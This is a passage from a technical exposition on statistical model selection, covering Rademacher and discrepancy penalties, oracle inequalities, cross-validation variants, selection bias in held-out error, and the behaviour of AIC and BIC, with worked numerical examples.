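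Rad(M) = E_σ [ max over f in M of (1/n) × (σ₁ℓ(f; z₁) + … + σₙℓ(f; zₙ)) ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in M then satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2Rad(M) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

With 1000 observations spread evenly over the cells, Rad(M) is about 0.040 for ten cells and 0.123 for a hundred. If the observations fall in only ten of the hundred cells, Rad(M) drops to about 0.040, although the model still contains 2^100 classifiers.

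Peter Bartlett, Stéphane Boucheron and Gábor Lugosi proposed a related penalty in 2002 that needs only one extra fit. Divide the sample into two halves, and write R̂₁(f) and R̂₂(f) for the error rates of f on them. The maximal discrepancy is the largest value of R̂₂(f) − R̂₁(f) in the model. To compute it, flip every label in the second half and fit the model again. A classifier's error rate on the altered data is

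½ × [R̂₁(f) + 1 − R̂₂(f)]

so minimising it maximises the discrepancy, and

maximal discrepancy = 1 − 2 × (training error on the altered data)

For the ten-cell model with coin-flip labels, the second fit has a training error of about 0.46, which gives a discrepancy of about 0.08.

On average, the maximal discrepancy is at least as large as the worst gap in the model:

E max [R(f) − R̂(f)] ≤ E max [R(f) − R̂₁(f)] ≤ E max [R̂₂(f) − R̂₁(f)]

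The first inequality holds because R̂ is the average of R̂₁ and R̂₂, and the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima. The second holds because R(f) is the mean of R̂₂(f) over all possible second halves. Replacing one observation changes the worst gap by at most 1/n and the discrepancy by at most 2/n, so the discrepancy plus 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) bounds the worst gap with probability at least 1 − δ.

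That extra term is 0.116 at n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, so the total for ten cells is about 0.20, well above the 0.073 from counting. Measuring flexibility therefore doesn't always give a smaller bound, but it helps when the observations cluster or the model is too complicated for counting.

### The oracle inequality

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, |R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ pen(k) for every model k and every f in it. As before, f̂ₖ is the fitted predictor of model k and f̄ₖ the one with the lowest risk. If k̂ is the model that minimises R̂(f̂ₖ) + pen(k), then with the same probability

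R(f̂_k̂) ≤ min over k of [R(f̄ₖ) + 2pen(k)]

The proof is a chain of four inequalities, valid for any k:

R(f̂_k̂) ≤ R̂(f̂_k̂) + pen(k̂) ≤ R̂(f̂ₖ) + pen(k) ≤ R̂(f̄ₖ) + pen(k) ≤ R(f̄ₖ) + 2pen(k)

The first and last steps use the bound on the gap. The second holds because k̂ has the lowest penalised training error, and the third because f̂ₖ has the lowest training error in model k. Subtracting the risk of the best possible predictor from both sides shows that the excess risk is at most the smallest value, over all the models, of the approximation error plus twice the penalty. In the cell example, if the best ten-cell classifier has a risk of 0.15, the selected classifier has a risk of at most 0.15 + 2 × 0.094, or about 0.34.

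For a fixed model, the penalty goes to zero as the sample grows. So if the family can approximate every classifier, the risk of the selected classifier approaches the lowest possible risk. Nobody can tell beforehand how many observations this will take, because the bound depends on which model contains a good predictor.

### What nesting adds

Most of these penalties shrink like 1/√n, but the estimation error often shrinks faster, as in least squares, where it is σ²D/n. A penalty that bounds the whole gap between training error and true error can therefore be far larger than the estimation error. In *Fast rates for estimation error and oracle inequalities for model selection*, Bartlett (2008) showed that for nested models, a tight bound on the estimation error can replace the bound on the gap.

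Koltchinskii (2006), in *Rejoinder*, gave a short proof of a version of this result. Let r(k) be a bound on the estimation error of model k that never decreases as k grows. Two conditions must hold for every model j and every f in it:

(a) R(f) − R(f̄ⱼ) ≤ 2[R̂(f) − R̂(f̂ⱼ)] + r(j)

(b) R̂(f) − R̂(f̂ⱼ) ≤ 2[R(f) − R(f̄ⱼ)] + r(j)

Choose k̂ to minimise R̂(f̂ₖ) + 4r(k). Then, for every j,

R(f̂_k̂) ≤ R(f̄ⱼ) + 9r(j)

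The proof has three cases.

- If j is at least k̂, the selected predictor belongs to model j, and (a) applies to it there. By the choice of k̂, its training error exceeds that of f̂ⱼ by at most 4r(j). Its risk is therefore within 2 × 4r(j) + r(j) = 9r(j) of the best in model j.
- If j is below k̂ and r(j) is at least r(k̂)/9, condition (a) in model k̂ puts the selected predictor's risk within r(k̂) ≤ 9r(j) of R(f̄_k̂). Because of nesting, R(f̄_k̂) is no larger than R(f̄ⱼ).
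- If j is below k̂ and r(j) is smaller than r(k̂)/9, the rule accepted a much larger penalty, so the training error must have fallen by more than 3r(k̂). By (b), applied to f̄ⱼ inside model k̂, R(f̄ⱼ) exceeds R(f̄_k̂) by at least r(k̂). The selected predictor is then at least as good as f̄ⱼ.

Each case compares two predictors inside one model that contains both, so the random variation they share cancels. In the running example, most of the variation in training error was likewise shared by all the models. Bartlett found the result surprising because any estimate of the approximation error itself may converge much more slowly than the penalty.

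The requirement that r never decreases can be a problem. Koltchinskii notes that a larger model can have a smaller bound on its estimation error, and that raising its penalty to restore the order is not always wise. Without nesting, the fast rate can disappear. He constructs N models, each containing one function, for which picking the function with the lowest training error leaves an excess risk of order √(ln N/n).

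### Why the bounds select models that are too small

The main objection to these penalties is that they are far larger than the real gap. In the earlier cell example, 1000 observations are spread evenly over 100 small cells, and in every small cell the more common label has probability 0.8. The small cells form ten large ones, and in each large cell nine of the small cells favour one label and the tenth favours the other. The penalties use the shares δ/2^k, and the errors are averaged over samples.

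| Cells | Training error | Penalty | Guaranteed risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.260 | 0.094 | 0.354 | 0.260 |
| 100 | 0.199 | 0.267 | 0.465 | 0.212 |

Structural risk minimisation selects the ten-cell model, although the hundred-cell model predicts better. The actual gap between training error and risk for a hundred cells is 0.013, about a twentieth of the penalty. The larger model has the lower risk from about 500 observations onwards, but the rule does not select it until about 8300. With the slower-shrinking shares δ/(k(k + 1)), the rule switches at about 3700.

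Part of the excess comes from the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities as if no two classifiers ever failed on the same sample. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) explains that this is crude when many of the classifiers have similar losses. Another part arises because the penalty has to hold for every source of data, including one that assigns labels by coin flip. Rademacher complexity doesn't avoid this. Under 0-1 loss, it multiplies each label by a random sign, and the result is another random sign, so the complexity is the same for clean labels as for noisy ones.

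The early successes that Vapnik reports don't answer the objection. On a postal database of handwritten digits, with 9709 training and 2007 test examples, a neural network trained by plain empirical risk minimisation misclassified 5.1% of the test digits. Adding a form of weight decay, which limits the size of the weights, lowered this to 4.1%, and smoothing the input images lowered it to 3.95%. Both methods build a nested family, so the improvements support trading fit against size. But the bound could not have guaranteed these error rates. Even with zero training error, Vapnik's formula guarantees a risk below 5% at that sample size only if the VC dimension is 14 or less, and such a network's VC dimension is far higher.

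### Local complexities and calibrated constants

One reply is to ignore predictors that no reasonable fit would select. Let M(r) be the set of predictors in a model whose risk is within r of the lowest in that model. If the estimation error is known to be at most r, only M(r) matters, and the losses of its members usually differ little from those of the best predictor. In a model with D coefficients under squared loss, the random fluctuations over M(r) are about a constant times √(rD/n). This gives a smaller bound on the estimation error, and the argument can be repeated with that bound in place of r.

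With D = 10, n = 1000 and the constant set to 1, starting at r = 1 gives 0.1, then 0.032, then 0.018, and the sequence settles at D/n = 0.01. A bound over the whole model would have stopped at 0.1. Koltchinskii calls the limit of this sequence a local complexity. In classification, it can fall to V/(na), where V is the VC dimension and a measures how far the labels are from coin flips. Without low noise or a suitably curved risk, the 1/√n rate is the best possible, according to *Oracle inequalities for computationally adaptive model selection* (2012).

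Local complexities have their own constants, which are often large. In their comments on Koltchinskii's work, Gilles Blanchard and Pascal Massart objected that such constants make the penalties useless in practice. Koltchinskii largely agreed, but he expected sharper constants to be "only a matter of time" and valued the theory for relating a model's performance to its structure. Two decades later, Sterkenburg still lists loose bounds on the VC dimension among the obstacles to using structural risk minimisation directly, and suggests that a separate validation set may be preferable when data are plentiful.

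The other reply is to keep the shape of the penalty and estimate its size from the data, as the slope heuristic does for least squares. In the cell example, any multiplier below about 0.35 would make the rule choose the hundred cells. The analyst gives up the guarantee, since a penalty cut to a third no longer bounds the gap for every source of data. The shape may also be wrong. No multiplier can make a penalty proportional to √(h/n) match a gap proportional to h/n at every model size.

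## Testing on data not used for fitting

Cp, AIC and the worst-case bounds correct training error by adding an estimate of how far it understates the risk. An analyst can avoid needing that estimate by keeping some observations out of the fit and measuring the error on them. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, attributes the bias of training error to using the data twice, to fit the model and then to check it.

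Held-out observations have no part in the fit. By the time the analyst scores them, the fitted predictor f̂ is a fixed function, so its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its risk:

E[held-out error, given f̂] = R(f̂)

The held-out observations must come from the same source as the data used for fitting and be independent of them. The noise, model size and fitting method don't matter.

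Take the four points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 3) again, and fit each polynomial to the first three only.

| Fit | Residual sum of squares on three points | Prediction at x = 3 | Squared error at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5.44 |
| Line | 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| Parabola | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Nesting forces the first column of numbers to fall as the degree rises, but it puts no constraint on the last.

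### Hold-out, K-fold and leave-one-out

The simplest method is hold-out:

1. Divide the n observations at random into a fitting part and a held-out part.
2. Fit every model on the fitting part.
3. Compute the average loss of each fitted predictor on the held-out part.
4. Select the model with the lowest held-out error and fit it again on all n observations.

One drawback is that step 2 uses fewer data, which raises the estimation error and favours smaller models. In the running example, the fourth regressor contributes 1.5/100 = 0.015 of signal per observation, and estimating its coefficient adds an error of 1 divided by the number of observations in the fit. With 80 observations this error is 0.0125, so model 4 is still slightly better than model 3, but with 50 it is 0.02 and model 3 is better.

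The held-out error is also noisy. With 20 observations held out, model 4's risk is 0.0025 lower than model 3's, but the difference between their held-out errors has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Whether hold-out includes the fourth regressor is therefore almost random. The first regressor lowers the risk by more than 0.6, so hold-out reliably includes it.

K-fold cross-validation reduces the noise by scoring every observation once:

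1. Divide the observations at random into K groups of equal size, called folds.
2. For each fold, fit the model on the other K − 1 folds and record its loss on every observation in the fold.
3. Average the n losses.

The analyst repeats this for every model, selects the one with the lowest average error and refits it on all the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case K = n, in which each fold is a single observation. The table compares the computation required for least squares with 100 observations.

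| Method | Observations in each fit | Observations scored | Fits per model | Rise in estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out of 20% | 80 | 20 | 1 | 25% |
| 5-fold | 80 | 100 | 5 | 25% |
| 10-fold | 90 | 100 | 10 | 11% |
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 100 | 100 | 1% |

Scoring all 100 observations lowers the standard deviation in the comparison of models 3 and 4 to about 0.03, which is still over ten times the gap between them. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) describe cross-validation as nearly unbiased but often highly variable. They propose bootstrap estimates instead, which come from refitting the model on samples drawn from the data with replacement. In their simulations, the gain in precision was equivalent to having about 60% more training data.

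Every step that uses the responses has to be inside the cross-validation loop. Suppose an analyst in Freedman's simulation screened the 50 noise predictors on all 100 rows and cross-validated only the second regression. Every held-out row would already have helped choose the predictors, so the cross-validated error would be too low. Random folds also fail in a time series, because a held-out value can be close to its neighbours in the data used for fitting.

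### From Larson to Stone

Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces the idea back to Larson's 1931 study of regression in education. Larson divided a sample at random, fitted a regression on one part and measured how much its multiple correlation shrank on the other. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, recounts that he did this because people normally use a regression equation on data other than those that produced it. Stone adds that Larson drew reckless conclusions from the size of the shrinkage. This provoked Wherry to devise the adjusted R² the same year, which addresses the same problem by correcting R² for the number of coefficients.

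In 1941 Horst found a similar drop when predicting success in marriage, and the size of the drop depended heavily on how he had built the predictor. In 1963, during a study of disputed authorship, Mosteller and Wallace suggested leaving out one case at a time. Lachenbruch developed the method for classification, and Mosteller and Tukey gave the first clear general description of it in 1968.

These writers mostly used held-out data to assess a predictor they had already chosen. Stone's contribution was to use the leave-one-out score to choose the predictor as well, and to keep choosing separate from assessing. Geisser independently arrived at the same method of choosing. Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

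### A shortcut for least squares

For least squares, leave-one-out needs only one fit per model instead of n. Let ŷᵢ be the fitted value of observation i in the full fit, and let hᵢ be its leverage, the amount by which ŷᵢ rises when yᵢ rises by 1. Let p be the prediction for observation i from the fit without it.

1. Replace yᵢ by p in the full data. The fit without observation i passes exactly through the new point, so it is still the best fit, and the fitted value there is p.
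2. The replacement changed the response by p − yᵢ, so it changed the fitted value by hᵢ(p − yᵢ). Therefore p = ŷᵢ + hᵢ(p − yᵢ).
3. Rearranging gives the leave-one-out error:

yᵢ − p = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ)

On the four points, the straight line has leverages 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 and residuals 0.1, 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4. Its leave-one-out errors are 0.33, 0.29, −1 and 1.33, and their squares sum to 2.97. The same calculation gives 8.44 for the constant and 20 for the parabola. The cubic has leverage 1 at every point, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. This is correct because the three points left after removing one do not determine a cubic. Leave-one-out selects the line, which has the smallest sum.

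Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, give the K-fold version of the identity, which uses a block of the leverage matrix for each fold. The identity also holds for ridge regression and spline smoothing, as long as λ stays fixed.

In the running example, suppose every column entry is +1 or −1. All 100 observations then have the same leverage, D/n, so the leave-one-out score is the training error divided by (1 − D/n)². The table gives expected sums over the 100 observations.

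| D | Training sum | Leave-one-out sum | New-data sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5 | 104.7 | 104.5 |
| 4 | 96 | 104.2 | 104 |
| 5 | 95 | 105.3 | 105 |
| 10 | 90 | 111.1 | 110 |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 150 |

Leave-one-out error is lowest at D = 4, as it should be. For small models it nearly equals the expected error on new responses. At D = 50 it is much higher, because each response is predicted from a fit that contains no observation at that point, while the expected error is for new responses at points already in the fit.

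### Agreement with Akaike's criterion

When D is small compared with n, 1/(1 − D/n)² is close to 1 + 2D/n. The leave-one-out sum is then about

RSS(D) + 2 × (RSS(D)/n) × D

This is Cp with the model's own training error in place of the noise variance. Stone (1977) extended the connection to maximum likelihood in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*. The score is the sum of each observation's log-density under the model fitted without that observation. The argument for one parameter follows, where gᵢ is the slope of the log-density of observation i at the estimate and J is the average curvature.

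1. Leaving out observation i moves the estimate by about gᵢ/(nJ), in the direction that suits observation i less.
2. The log-density of observation i therefore falls by about gᵢ²/(nJ).
3. Over all n observations, the falls add up to the average of gᵢ² divided by J.

With several parameters, this total becomes Takeuchi's correction. If the model contains the true density, the correction equals k, and the leave-one-out score is approximately L(θ̂) − k, which is AIC without its factor of −2. Stone called his derivation heuristic, and it requires the model to contain the true density.

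If the model is false, leave-one-out cross-validation has an advantage over AIC because it includes Takeuchi's correction without estimating the two matrices. In the earlier example of a normal model with the wrong variance, leaving out one observation at a time lowers the log-likelihood by about 4, which is the correct penalty.

For the coin with seven heads in ten throws, leaving out a head gives an estimate of 6/9 for the probability of heads, and leaving out a tail gives 7/9. Minus twice the leave-one-out score is 14.70, compared with an AIC of 14.22. The fair coin scores 13.86 on both measures, which is lower, so both methods select it. Both methods can also keep useless parameters, no matter how much data there is.

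### Three rules on the same classification problem

Kearns and colleagues compared a held-out test with two penalties on their switching functions, where the true function has 100 segments and 20% of the labels are wrong. They drew samples of up to 3000 examples, computed the exact error of each selected function against the noise-free labels, and averaged over ten trials. Write R̂ for the training error of the best function with at most d switches. The three rules were:

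- Guaranteed risk. Minimise R̂ + (d/n)(1 + √(1 + R̂n/d)). This is Vapnik's bound without its logarithmic factor, which had made the rule uncompetitive. Without that factor, the total no longer provably bounds the risk.
- Minimum description length, a principle of Jorma Rissanen's. Choose the function that gives the shortest code for the labels. The code lists where the function switches and which labels it gets wrong. Per example, its length is about H(R̂) + H(d/n) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).
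- Hold-out. Fit on 90% of the examples and select the d with the fewest mistakes on the remaining 10%.

No rule was best at every sample size, as Kearns and colleagues report.

| Examples | Switches, guaranteed risk | Switches, description length | Switches, hold-out | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1000 | Too few, about 40 at n = 500 | Enough to fit every label, about 200 at n = 500 | Approaches 100 faster than guaranteed risk, but erratically | Description length |
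| About 1000 to 2500 | Reaches 100 at about n = 1500 | Still fits every label, about 650 at n = 2000 | Overshoots 100, though far less than description length | Guaranteed risk |
| Above about 2500 | 100 | Drops suddenly to 100 | Near 100 without settling | Nearly equal, with hold-out slightly worse |

The sudden drop occurs when the lower of two minima changes. At n = 2000, a function with 100 switches gets about 20% of the labels wrong and needs H(0.2) + H(0.05) = 1.01 bits per example. Fitting every label takes about 676 switches and needs only H(0.338) = 0.92 bits, so the rule overfits. At n = 4000 the totals are 0.89 and 0.91 bits, so the rule chooses the function with 100 switches. With 40% of the labels wrong, the rule was still overfitting at n = 15,000.

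Changing the penalty's weight did not produce a rule that worked in every setting. Halving the guaranteed-risk penalty improved the results in small samples, but the rule overfitted in larger ones and took longer than description length to return to 100. Increasing the description-length penalty caused underfitting. Without label noise, all three rules performed about equally well.

Hold-out did not have the lowest error at any sample size, but it was always fairly close to the best rule. The other two rules each did badly over some range of sample sizes. This is one artificial problem with a single input, so the ranking may not hold for other problems.

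### Why hold-out is hard to beat by much

Kearns and colleagues also proved that if hold-out keeps back m of the n observations, its expected error is at most that of any other selection rule applied to n − m observations, plus a term of order √(ln(n)/m). The only condition is that the other rule never selects a model whose size grows faster than some power of n.

The extra term comes from the bound for finite models. After fitting, there are only N fixed predictors to compare, one for each model. For N = 100, m = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the bound puts every held-out error within 0.064 of the corresponding risk, so the selected predictor's risk is within 0.13 of the lowest. The bound does not depend on the sizes of the models. The earlier penalty for a hundred cells at n = 1000 was larger, at 0.267, because it had to cover all 2^100 classifiers in the model, while a held-out test covers only the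 one fitted from each model.

Fitting on n − m observations instead of all n can greatly increase the error. Some models learn almost nothing until the sample reaches a certain size and then improve abruptly. If that size lies between n − m and n, hold-out misses the improvement. Holding out fewer observations reduces this risk but makes the held-out score noisier.

### A theorem against penalties

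Kearns and colleagues prove that no function of training error and model size does well on every problem. Their result applies to any rule that selects the d minimising G(R̂, d/n), where G is continuous and increases with both arguments. For every sample size n, there are two problems such that the rule's risk on at least one of them exceeds the lowest available risk by a constant that does not shrink with n. Hold-out comes close to the lowest risk on both.

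The proof pairs problems that need opposite choices. The numbers here illustrate it for a noise rate of 20%.

- Problem A uses the switching functions. The true function never switches, so d = 0 is best, and every cn extra switches raise the risk by at least c/2. The training error falls gradually, and stays above a straight line that starts at 0.16 and reaches zero at d = 0.32n.
- Problem B uses parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Its training error stays at 0.1 until d reaches n/2, then drops to zero. The risk is at least 0.1 for every d below n/2 and zero at n/2.

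If the rule selects a model of size below n/2 in problem B, that model's risk is at least 0.1 too high, and the theorem holds. Otherwise the rule selects some size d* of at least n/2, where the training error is zero. G therefore ranks zero error at size d* ahead of an error of 0.1 at any size below n/2.

In problem A the training error at d* is also zero, so d* gets the same score as in problem B. For every d up to 0.12n, the training error in problem A is at least 0.1, so these models score no better than they did in problem B, and worse than d*. The rule must therefore select more than 0.12n switches, and its risk in problem A is at least 0.06 too high.

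Problem-specific constants do not fix such rules, because the same conflict can arise when the model family and input distribution stay the same and only the true function changes. But the theorem covers only rules that judge each model by two numbers. It does not cover the slope heuristic, which sets its constant from the whole curve of training errors, or Rademacher penalties, which also use the inputs. Kearns and colleagues conclude that anyone who prefers a penalty to a held-out test should have concrete evidence that it works better on the problem at hand.

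### The bias from choosing the lowest held-out error

The held-out error of one predictor is an unbiased estimate of its risk, but the lowest held-out error among many predictors tends to underestimate the risk of the predictor that achieved it. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so every classifier has a risk of 50%, and an analyst tests N unrelated classifiers on the same 100 held-out cases. Each held-out error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the lowest is about 42% for 10 classifiers, 37.5% for 100 and 34% for 1000. The lowest error is biased because the analyst uses the held-out data to choose the classifier, just as fitting uses the training data to choose parameters.

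The bias grows slowly with N, roughly as √(2 ln N) standard deviations. It is smaller for neighbouring models in a nested family because their predictions, and therefore their scores, are nearly the same.

Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, collect examples from the literature in which the error on held-out data was far below the error on new data. Choosing among 100,000 classifiers on random labels gave an average leave-one-out error of 16.8%, although the true error was 50%. A nearest-neighbour classifier of sonar signals had a leave-one-out error of 3% and a test error of 25%. Another classifier, tuned on 64 validation cases, had an error of about 4% on those cases and about 20% on new ones.

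Selection can distort the choice as well as the reported score. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained three neural network architectures on three image datasets, with 50 runs per combination, for a total of 450. Statistics from early in training may predict part of the variation in final accuracy between runs. Subtracting the predictable part would make the average accuracy more precise. If a statistic has correlation ρ with the final accuracy, the variance falls by the fraction ρ².

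Each run had between 672 and 1719 candidate statistics. Huang sorted them into five families, such as validation scores and gradient sizes, and looked for the best statistic in each family for each of the nine combinations of architecture and dataset, which made 45 cases. When Huang used all 50 runs to pick the statistic, the adjustment appeared to reduce the variance in 44 of the 45 cases. Huang then repeated the search using only about 40 runs at a time and tested the adjustment on the runs left out, where it increased the variance in 39 of the 45 cases.

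Huang interprets the first result as evidence that the logs contain useful information that is hard to find, but this is too generous for the ResNet-18 networks. The largest squared correlation that Huang found for them in hindsight was 18.8%. Among 700 independent statistics with no connection to accuracy, the largest over 50 runs would typically be about 20%. The candidates overlap, so chance alone would produce somewhat less than 20%, but 18.8% is still weak evidence of any signal. The evidence is stronger for the ConvNeXt-Tiny networks, where a search through the whole pool still reduced the variance on the runs left out by 13% to 34%.

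Huang also tried a single statistic chosen in advance, the validation loss a third of the way through training, which needs no correction for searching among several statistics. With 50 runs per model, using it narrowed the confidence interval by 2% to 9% in eight of nine comparisons between models.

### Nested cross-validation

To measure a selected model's error fairly, the analyst needs to test it on observations that were not used to fit or select it. Nested cross-validation does this with two loops. The inner loop selects a model, and the outer loop measures its error on observations left out of the inner loop. "Nested" refers to the loops, not to nested models.

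1. Divide the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining data, run ordinary cross-validation for every candidate and select the best.
3. Fit the selected candidate on all of the remaining data and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

Stone's 1974 paper describes the leave-one-out version of nested cross-validation under the name "two-deep" analysis. Nested cross-validation estimates the risk of the whole procedure, including model selection, because different outer folds may select different models. With ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 20 candidates, it takes 2000 fits in the inner loops and ten more for the outer scores.

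Cao and Stringer use the same name for a different procedure, by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, which puts an interval around the prediction error of a model chosen beforehand. With five folds and the recommended 200 repetitions, this procedure requires 3000 fits. Cao and Stringer reduce that to one fit for penalised regressions such as ridge.

Nested cross-validation corrects the reported error but leaves the selected model unchanged. Cory-Wright and Gómez also use the outer loop to change the selection. They add a measure of instability to each candidate's cross-validation error. For each fold, they calculate how much the losses change on average when the fit omits that fold, and they use the largest of these averages. The outer loop sets the weight of this term, and a weight of zero gives ordinary cross-validation.

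On 13 real regression datasets, this lowered the average test error by 5.6% for sparse regression and 6.8% for regression trees. Ordinary cross-validation had understated the test error by 12.3% for sparse regression and by 10.3% for trees. With the instability term, the reported error was slightly too high instead, by 5.8% and 0.2%. But for a simplified form of ridge regression, Cory-Wright and Gómez prove that the extra term improves prediction when the signal is weak relative to the noise and worsens it when the signal is strong.

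### Confidence intervals for the difference between two models

A difference between two models' cross-validation scores could be due to chance. The usual 95% interval for this difference is calculated as if the n per-observation differences in loss were independent, so its half-width is about 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √n. The per-observation differences are not independent, because the fits share most of their data. Cao and Stringer note that no unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation score is possible from a single run.

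The usual interval is still correct in large samples if the fits are stable enough. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, state the condition as a ratio:

r = nγ/σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the loss, or of the difference in loss, across test observations. γ measures how much that loss changes when one training observation is replaced, ignoring any change that is the same for all test observations. The interval is valid if r goes to zero as n grows.

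A single model usually meets the condition, because σ² stays constant while γ shrinks. When two models converge to the same predictor, σ² shrinks too. Bayle and colleagues worked out the rates for comparing two soft-thresholding fits with slightly different penalties, such as λ = √n and λ = √n + 1. Soft-thresholding is a close relative of the lasso that moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/n and sets those no larger than λ/n in absolute value to exactly zero.

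| Quantity | One soft-thresholded fit | Difference between two soft-thresholded fits | Difference between two ridge fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² | constant | 1/n² | 1/n² |
| γ | 1/n² | 1/n^2.5 | 1/n⁴ |
| r | 1/n | √n | 1/n |

Regressors with no real effect make the comparison unstable. Their estimated coefficients vary by about 1/√n and the two thresholds differ by 1/n, so each coefficient has a probability of about 1/√n of falling between the thresholds. It is then zero in one fit and nonzero in the other, and replacing one observation can reverse this. One such regressor is enough to make r grow. The comparison is stable if every regressor has a real effect. It was also stable in simulations of ridge regression, where coefficients change smoothly.

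Bayle and colleagues prove the same instability for the lasso. In simulations with ten regressors, six of them useless, the intervals for a single fit were accurate, but those for the difference between two fits were too narrow even with 100,000 observations. More data do not help, because r grows with n. The proof covers two closely related methods on well-behaved data and does not establish how common the failure is. It does show that the comparison between two models can be unstable even when each model is stable on its own.

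Lei describes a method that keeps every model whose risk is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest, instead of choosing one. The method relies on confidence intervals for the differences in risk between models, so those differences have to be stable.

Bayle and colleagues offer a safe way to compare two models' errors, which starts with a 97.5% interval for each. If the intervals are 0.20 to 0.24 and 0.19 to 0.23, the difference lies between 0.20 − 0.23 = −0.03 and 0.24 − 0.19 = 0.05 with at least 95% confidence in large samples. This requires only that each model's own interval is valid. The result can be much wider than necessary because it ignores that the two errors usually rise and fall together. Whether a narrower interval is possible when only the separate models are known to be stable remains an open question.

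## Finding the true model or predicting well

AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation can keep useless parameters, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the model. A biologist who asks how many of an animal's past steps influence its next one wants the right number. A forecaster wants accurate predictions, which one useless coefficient barely changes when the sample is large.

Arlot and Celisse call finding the true model identification and predicting well estimation. A rule is suited to identification if it is consistent, meaning that its probability of selecting the true model tends to one as the sample grows, and to estimation if it is efficient. Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, defines efficiency through the squared distance between the fitted values and the signal. The ratio of this distance for the selected model to that for the oracle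 must tend to one as the sample grows.

*Evaluation and selection of models* (2008) calls a selection rule conservative if it almost never omits a real effect in large samples but may keep useless terms. AIC is conservative when the family has a fixed number of models and one of them is true.

### How often AIC keeps a useless parameter

*Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) explains that AIC adds a parameter when doing so raises the maximised log-likelihood by more than 1. By Wilks's theorem, a useless parameter produces such a gain with probability about 0.157, the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 2. This approximation does not depend on the sample size, so the error rate is about the same for a thousand observations as for a million. In the running example with normal noise, the chi-square probability is exact.

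Chaurasia and Harel (2013), in *Model selection rates of information based criteria*, simulated regressions with two real predictors and up to 2000 observations. AIC's rate of finding the true model levelled off near 0.85 with one useless predictor among the candidates and near 0.37 with six. These rates are close to 0.843 and 0.843⁶ = 0.36, as expected if AIC tested each useless predictor separately and left it out with probability 0.843. Selection by AIC works this way when the candidates include every subset of the predictors.

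A fixed order gives more protection, because AIC can reach a late useless regressor only by also accepting the earlier ones. Let Xⱼ be a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom minus 2, the improvement in AIC from the j-th useless regressor. The sum

Sₘ = X₁ + … + Xₘ

is then the advantage of the model with m useless regressors over the true model. This sum is a random walk that drifts down by 1 per step on average. AIC selects the order at which the walk is highest, so it finds the true order if no Sₘ is positive.

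With one useless regressor on offer, the probability of this is 0.843. With two, X₁ and S₂ must both be at most zero:

1. The two steps have the same distribution, so the event "S₂ ≤ 0 and X₁ ≤ 0" is as probable as "S₂ ≤ 0 and X₂ ≤ 0".
2. If S₂ ≤ 0, at least one of the steps is at most zero. If both steps are, then S₂ ≤ 0 automatically.
3. The two probabilities in step 1 therefore add up to P(S₂ ≤ 0) + P(X₁ ≤ 0 and X₂ ≤ 0), and each is half of that.

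The result is (0.865 + 0.843²)/2 = 0.787. Spitzer's lemma extends this kind of reordering to a walk of any length. For an endless family,

P(true order) = exp(−[P(χ²₁ > 2)/1 + P(χ²₂ > 4)/2 + P(χ²₃ > 6)/3 + …])

where χ²ₘ is a chi-square variable with m degrees of freedom. The probabilities are 0.157, 0.135, 0.112, 0.092 and so on. The bracket adds up to 0.340, so AIC finds the true order with probability 0.71.

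Reordering the steps also shows that the position of the highest point has the same distribution as the number of positive sums. The expected number of useless parameters is therefore 0.157 + 0.135 + 0.112 + 0.092 + …, or about 0.94. In *On Model Selection and the ARC Sine Laws*, Woodroofe (1982) likewise found about one useless parameter, even in large samples. The arc sine laws describe how long a random walk stays positive.

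*Memory in biological Lévy walks from the dynamic-entropy formalism* (2026) uses the same random-walk argument and tests AIC on simulated movements with a known memory depth. AIC overestimated the depth in 21% to 25% of cases. The formula gives 21% when the family includes two orders above the true one and 24% when it includes three.

AIC's extra regressors worsen prediction only slightly. If AIC always includes the four real regressors of the running example, the extra ones raise the expected new-data sum from 104 to about 106.6. The increase is more than 0.94 units because AIC keeps useless regressors only when they fit the noise unusually well.

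### The Bayesian information criterion

Schwarz's 1978 paper approached the choice by asking which model is most probable given the data. Suppose that all the models are equally probable beforehand, and that each has a prior density g(θ) for its k parameters. The probability of the data under a model is its likelihood averaged over the prior, called the marginal likelihood:

p(data | M) = ∫ e^(L(θ)) g(θ) dθ

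Laplace's method approximates this integral in large samples. For one parameter, with J the average curvature of the log-likelihood per observation:

1. Near its peak, L(θ) is approximately L(θ̂) − nJ(θ − θ̂)²/2, so e^(L(θ)) is a narrow bell curve of height e^(L(θ̂)).
2. The prior hardly changes across such a narrow curve, so g(θ̂) can replace g(θ).
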